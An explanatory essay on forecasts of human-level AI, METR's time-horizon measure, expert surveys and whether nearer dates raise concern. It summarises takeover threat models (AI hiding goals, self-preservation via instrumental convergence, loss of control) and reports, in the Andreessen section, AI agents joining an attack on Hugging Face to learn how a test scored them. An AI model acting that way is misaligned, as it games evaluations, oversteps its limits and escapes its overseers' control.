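# Near-Term Human-Level AI and the Case for Caution

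## What does it mean to say that human-level AI is near?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Most forecasters place it in the future, but the boundary is unclear, and a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing models already qualify. For most of the history of computing, AGI was a distant prospect. Since about 2020, the progress of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) has persuaded many researchers and most heads of AI companies that AGI could arrive within years, and some of them also think it could kill everyone.

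A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. "Short" timelines put most of the probability within about ten years. People usually summarize the distribution as a single year, which leaves out whether that year is the peak or the median and how likely much later dates are. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published his distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, had a median of 2030, and gave about a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

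Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI research and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems partly or wholly without people, could make it short. Takeoff can be short even if the timeline is long. For example, an AGI that arrives in 2040 and improves itself within weeks would leave people less time to react than one that arrives in 2028 and improves over a decade.

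Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A catastrophe, in this debate, is harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. Writers describe three main routes to it. In loss of control, developers build a system more capable than themselves without aligning it, and people cannot correct it or switch it off. In misuse, a person or a state kills huge numbers of people by using a capable system to do something they previously lacked the skill to do, such as making a pandemic pathogen. In concentration of power, the few executives or officials who command the AI no longer need anyone else's labour or obedience, and the rest of humanity permanently loses power.

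The word "optimism" is confusing here because writers use it both for the belief that AGI will come soon and for the belief that it will go well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is an optimist in both senses. He has predicted AGI for 2029 since 1999, according to jdinkla's public tracker of AGI forecasts, and he looks forward to it. Kokotajlo expects it soon and dreads it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that language models lead to human-level AI, and that a superintelligent machine would care about its own survival unless someone programmed it to. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, later than most people in this debate, but still treats the danger as a reason for "due caution".

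Forecasts of human-level AI depend even more on definitions than on the forecaster's temperament. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) reports that the median date in expert surveys moves by more than seventy years when the question changes from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to AI that can fully automate all occupations. The best-known example is the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Its published medians were 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. That gap is 69 years, slightly smaller than Wesney describes, and the first question covered every task, not only cognitive ones. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to beat people at every task by 2047 should expect the same for every occupation by then. The gap is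 therefore evidence of how wording affects forecasts, and very little evidence about the technology. Forecasters who disagree by a decade or two may be forecasting different things, which is the first thing to check.

### METR's time horizon

Arguments for short timelines lean heavily on one chart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes what it calls the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do a suite of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

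P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Anyone who wants 80% reliability has to settle for shorter tasks; if b is 1, they are a quarter as long. So a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a working day. It means that, on tasks of this type which take a person eight hours, the model succeeds about as often as a coin lands heads.

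METR estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about twelve hours. The doubling time depends on the starting date. In January 2026, METR put it at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months, and several other estimates from 2026 are close to that. Doubling every four months means an eightfold rise each year. If a model can do one-hour tasks today, its successors would be able to do a day's work in one year and more than a working week's in two.

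METR's tasks then became too easy for the models. When a model passes nearly every task, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May 2026 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least" 16 hours and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive because someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to time it properly.

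METR tried to fix the measure in the autumn. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They added far longer tasks, for which METR estimated the human time, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which is used to train the models, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much less well where success is vague or takes months to show, as in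 choosing a research direction. How far progress on checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check is probably the biggest open question in the forecasting debate.

Even within its range, the time horizon can double at a constant pace while the rate of progress in ability changes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizon for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, dropping METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and rises almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

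Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the METR trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the models can handle only much shorter tasks in messy real work. At 80% reliability, he writes, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the METR chart predicted. He thinks any benchmark a computer can grade will favour clear-cut tasks, and does not think METR was careless. However, the most startling forecasts of late 2026 rest on Anthropic, and Naam used little or no data from the company because it had not published comparable figures.

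### How near forecasters put it in late 2026

The forecasts that attract the most attention come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes, month by month, how AI takes over AI research and then quickly surpasses human ability. Readers took the title as a prediction, but according to a note added later, the group considered 2027 the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Part of the scenario's authority came from Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right, apart from misses such as expecting American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 when they came in 2022. That assessment is not independent, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario.

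Kokotajlo's own dates have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median from roughly 2070 in 2018 to roughly 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, with some loose conversion between differently worded questions. After *AI 2027*, the dates first moved later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's shift was a judgement call. Impressed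 by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

By August the AI Futures Project wanted to anchor its forecasts to something other than METR's chart. It conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Its preferred substitute was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. For the simplest version of the method, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the automated coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months gives late 2027, and one of seven months gives early 2029.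 The result depends heavily on an uplift estimate that comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who, the group admits, probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The sharpest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They were responding to METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive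 before 2029. Both new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, since the group has left politics out and forecast only what is technically feasible since August.

The group tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from keeping only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate, and the latest from extending the trend in what employees say about their own productivity. Nearly all the methods draw on data from the same company, so their rough agreement is limited evidence that they are right. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's figures implied, which is a reason to doubt the model as well as a reason to update the forecast. The group acknowledged that it wrote in haste. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic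 in October 2026* (2026) influenced the group more than any other document, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Others revised their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also suspected that some people revising their dates in November were catching up with evidence that had been public for months.

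Metaculus, a forecasting site, aggregates predictions from a broader group of volunteers. Between about 2020 and 2025, their average estimate of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five. In 2026, the forecast moved later on at least one question. The median date for "weakly general AI" was October 2027 as of December 2025, according to jdinkla, and August 2028 by late July 2026, according to Metaculus's own list. The same list showed October 2032 for a more demanding question about the first general AI system. That question includes physical work by a robot, so differing definitions again explain part of the four-year gap. Both July figures predate METR's November report.

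The developers give the earliest and loosest dates. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company with making a prediction that could fail, tries to make it precise enough to test, and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a wider range, possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. OpenAI has a narrower goal for March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated five to ten years in March 2025 and "maybe within five years" in 2026, according to jdinkla, with one or two breakthroughs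 still to come. These people know things that outsiders do not, but they are also raising money on the strength of their predictions.

### Expectation and warning, from Turing to the laboratories

The first people to take thinking machines seriously were also among the first to worry about them. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would often pass for a person in a short typed conversation. In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

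Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act so fast that human criticism comes too late. If we cannot interfere once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. Later writers call this the alignment problem.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines, could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth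 century. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, but in 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these scattered warnings into a systematic argument that a machine far more capable than people could outmanoeuvre them wherever its goals differed from theirs, and might hide those goals until nobody could stop it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also acknowledged that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies.

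By then people who held both beliefs had begun to found companies. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year Legg told an interviewer that he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he helped found OpenAI with a group that included Elon Musk, who had been giving similar warnings. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in September 2026, it told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

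## Do people who expect it soon worry more?

On average they do, but the link looks weak. The most direct evidence is a poll of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked each person for the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely to arrive, and for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25 between date and risk. About 6% of the variation in risk goes with the date (the correlation squared). In a group that small, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong roughly one time in twenty.

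The true link could be stronger or weaker than that. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and nearly everyone there already took the danger seriously, so the answers varied little, which could hide a stronger link. But the deadline in the question creates some correlation by itself, because someone who expects AGI in 2095 cannot see much chance of it destroying humanity before 2100, however dangerous they think it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly points out that each such estimate, usually called P(doom), already includes the person's views on when AGI will come, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope.

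### Near or far, worried or not

Kokotajlo, Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton all expect AGI soon and fear what it could do. Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, used to think AGI was thirty to fifty years away. In 2023 he decided that it could be much closer, and left Google to speak freely about the danger. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer, once thought AGI was decades or centuries away and now thinks it might take a few years. Both men became more worried as their dates moved closer. This is some evidence that expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more, but well-known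 researchers who changed their minds are not a random sample.

Amodei also has great hopes for AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argued that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, and in 2025 he put the chance that things go really badly at 25%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, long expected a fairly gradual takeoff and thought people could make AI safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

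The best-known hopeful account of human-level AI arriving soon is Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). Altman wrote that takeoff had already started, and predicted AI systems with original insights in 2026 and robots that do useful physical work in 2027. He thought people would adapt, because each advance seems small as they live through it and they soon take it for granted. He still wanted developers to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By September 2026 he had moved closer to the worried camp. When Amodei called for slower development, Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

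Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, rejects the danger altogether. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that a machine, not being alive, has no goals and no reason to kill anyone. The essay gives no date for AGI, although it treats AI tutors and AI scientists as the start of a new era. Its argument doesn't need one, because if machines cannot have goals, it makes no difference how soon they become intelligent. But a machine doesn't need to want anything in Andreessen's sense to pursue a goal or to be dangerous. A chess program pursues a win, and in July 2026, according to SMARTmania, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them.

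Other people are calm because they think there is plenty of time. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning group, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. LeCun belongs in this group because of his doubts about language models, but he also expects engineers to solve the safety problem as they design better machines.

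Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories had electric power for about forty years before it raised their productivity much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people, sometimes for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

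If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model can improve very quickly while its effect on the world grows slowly, which gives people time to notice and correct failures. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power. It would gain power only if people connected it to something important and stopped supervising it, and the two expect companies and regulators to resist that while the machine is unreliable. So they want governments to help society withstand accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting who may build strong models. They think the date of AGI matters little because no single invention marks the point at which the economy changes.

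Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor point out that workers can adopt AI without waiting for their employers. Many doctors already consult chatbots about treatment while their hospitals are still deliberating. A more serious objection is that recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on customers, because an AI company can use its own models for research long before hospitals and factories trust them. The history of electricity has no parallel to this, since generators couldn't design better generators. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers would still have to learn from real use, which takes time. Nobody knows how much of AI research depends on that kind of learning.

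Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AGI is far off but still wants strict regulation. He has spent years documenting the errors of language models, and in 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to oversee AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that a machine can do great harm without being very intelligent if enough people rely on it. He worries more about unreliable systems, fraud and disinformation than about extinction. Ord is the clearer case because he does fear a catastrophe.

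### What researchers and forecasters answered

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at the leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That year was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the first one. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

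Changes in the median date and median risk do not establish that nearer dates made researchers more worried. The dates moved most between 2022 and 2023, by about twelve years, but the median risk stayed at 5%. People also answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians also cannot show whether the same researchers give early dates and high risks, because that requires comparing each person's two answers.

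The same surveys show that researchers can be both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the fourth survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

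Critics, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, think surveys like these inflate the risk, partly because worried people may be more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to almost the same question from the audience before a public event at Harvard. Grace (2025) replied in *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate her group's method. Most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is some evidence against this bias, but the worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer. The survey probably has too few respondents from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names, and this probably makes the forecast dates later.

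In a smaller survey, many researchers expected AGI soon without expecting a bad outcome. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Two-thirds said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative. So even if all the pessimists expected AGI that soon, more than a third of all respondents expected it and did not foresee a bad outcome. Still, nearly two-thirds of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

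Some comparisons between groups find that those who expect human-level AI sooner worry more, and others find that they worry less. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked them when AI would have an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and how they thought AI would affect the United States over twenty years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their answers.

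| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Groups that expected progress sooner were more hopeful. The public's pessimism fits an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

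But the institute found the opposite order in its 2022 tournament of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The AI experts expected AGI earlier than the superforecasters and were more worried. The AI experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 12%, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. Experts, superforecasters and ordinary citizens also differ in training, temperament and how much they use AI, so these comparisons are weak evidence of whether expecting AGI sooner makes people worry more.

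In 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at limited cost. The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected the best model to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but one reached 3.1 hours in early May, while the survey was still open.

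### What happens when people read that AGI is near

If expecting AGI soon causes worry, persuading people that it is near should make them more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came close to testing this. It randomly assigned 111 people with experience or training in machine learning to one of four short readings. One came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. Another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

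Field's survey also found a strong correlation between wanting AGI sooner and worrying less about it. This is easy to misread as a finding about when people expect AGI, and it is unsurprising, since people who fear something would like it to come later. Two other statements in the survey relate more closely to expected dates. First, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Answers to this statement correlated with other beliefs about risk, but it combines a date and an attitude. Second, safety researchers rated the claim that existing methods can produce AGI at an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 for academics. The safety researchers were also far less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only about ten of them, and some had probably chosen the job because they were worried.

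Field thinks the deeper division is between people who picture AI as a tool they can control and people who picture it as an agent they can't control. Those who picture a tool tended to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. They were also less familiar with ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Being unfamiliar with these ideas might make people less worried, or people might not read about safety because they are less worried. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23.

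Larger experiments on the public have varied how AI's dangers are presented more than when it is expected to arrive. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In 2024, AI Impacts informally tested ten arguments for existential risk on about 500 people. These studies help show whether warnings persuade people. To isolate the effect of the date, an experimenter would have to describe the same AI and change only the year it arrives.

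### "Secretly still mostly about timelines"

People who expect AGI at about the same time still disagree widely about its risks. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that this dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines", but timelines to a later event. A decade ago people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now many sceptics also expect AGI, or at least something they call AGI, within ten years, but she suspects they expect the world to change very slowly afterwards.

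Cotra illustrates the difference with physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the rate of the past two decades, these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all of their scientists' intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, with little visible effect, and then produce centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. People who expect what Cotra calls a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and machines, but they still expect an unrecognisable world within years. She suspects most sceptics think research would speed up modestly, or that AI would merely stop it from slowing down.

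If a country's six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, it can impose its will on everyone else. A misaligned AI could kill everyone if it can quickly invent a plague and machines to maintain itself without people. If AI adds only half a percentage point to economic growth, neither danger looks urgent. Cotra adds that people who predict the very earliest dates often mean a milder form of AGI, which makes the wait between their "AGI" and a transformed world look longer than it is.

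The best test of her claim is an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. For weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, studied the arguments and debated one another. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither side moved much towards the other. Rosenberg (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

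Disagreement about when AI would become capable does not explain that gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. The most effective one they found, independent evaluators concluding that a model had highly dangerous abilities, would have narrowed an average gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. The concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups were much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, although "severe harm" here included very low wellbeing as well as extinction and population collapse.

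This result supports Cotra less strongly than it appears to, because the year in which AI displaces humans is a poor measure of the speed of change. A sceptic who expects people to keep control of very powerful machines will also give a late date, or none. Some of the four-century gap may therefore reflect disagreement about control rather than speed. The results also can't be generalised to experts as a whole, because there were only 11 people on each side and the institute chose them because they disagreed.

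Other evidence measures the pace of change more cleanly. For *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to suppose rapid AI progress. The median expert still gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10% or more a year in 2050. Many experts can evidently imagine very capable AI in an economy that grows at a roughly familiar rate. The panel's experts thought that by 2040 AI would most likely rank with electricity in historical importance, a comparison Narayanan and Kapoor also make. They gave an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans.

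Narayanan and Kapoor have partly confirmed Cotra's diagnosis. Late in 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes the opposite future. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two camps, the most prominent in the debate, still disagreed about how likely that was, so their dispute on this point is about timing.

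Cotra's account works less well for people who expect the world to change quickly but disagree about the danger. Altman expected the 2030s to differ enormously from any earlier time, and in 2025 he was far more cheerful about it than Kokotajlo. Andreessen's confidence depends on what he thinks machines are. People like these disagree mainly about whether developers can align and control a superhuman system, and a forecast of when it will arrive doesn't answer that question. How soon people expect a transformed world probably explains most of the disagreement between those who worry and those who compare AI to electricity, but much less of the disagreement among people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

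### Are the warnings marketing?

Some sceptics have a simpler explanation, that people at AI companies say AGI is both imminent and dangerous because saying so is profitable. They argue that investors will want a share of a product powerful enough to end the world, and that fear could bring rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Ng made the second argument in a 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, saying that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Andreessen compared the movement to regulate AI to the campaign for American Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers supported them because the ban made smuggling profitable. He thinks the AI movement also contains both sincere believers and people who would profit from regulation.

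The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon expected the usual suspicion and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". He claimed that executives use moderate language with the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe, but nobody else can check his account of those private conversations.

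The charge does not easily explain warnings from people who gain nothing by them. Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys do not work for the leading companies, yet their median estimate of the risk was still 10%. That is a milder claim than Hubinger's, because it covers an unlimited period and includes permanent loss of power. The theory about regulation is also hard to square with OpenAI's opposition to a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The bill was a good opportunity for a company that wanted to shut out small rivals, because it left small developers alone.

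Still, people inside the companies are unreliable sources on the risks of their own work, and some admit it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Their colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because her lab pays her. Palisade recruited through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more willing to take part, so the interviews cannot show how common these worries are among insiders.

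Commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt the companies' dates for AGI than their warnings of danger. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money whether or not the technology is safe. But commercial interest may not explain the whole gap between the companies' dates and those of outside researchers, whose answers to the fourth AI Impacts survey were nearly two years old when it was published. Warnings of extinction are an odder way to sell a product, because they alarm customers and investors and invite the kind of regulation that Andreessen, who invests in AI companies himself, wants to avoid.

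## Why would a nearer date give safety more weight?

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, but governments and companies still have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for it. The minimal argument for caution treats this as a decision under uncertainty:

1. Nobody can rule out that AGI will arrive within ten years.
2. If it arrives before people have good safeguards, it could cause a catastrophe.
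3. Good safeguards take years to develop.
4. So people should start developing them now.

Only the claim about ten years involves a date, and AGI arriving by then only has to be possible. A catastrophe would be about as bad in 2060 as in 2030. How long it takes to put safeguards in place depends on engineering and politics, not on forecasts of AGI. If safeguards took forty years, people would have to start now even if AGI were certain to be forty years away.

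The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a story retold in Time's *Stuart Russell*. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30–50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Few people would think thirty years was too far off to start preparing. Unlike the aliens, though, AGI will arrive only if people build it, so the story leaves out the option of building it later.

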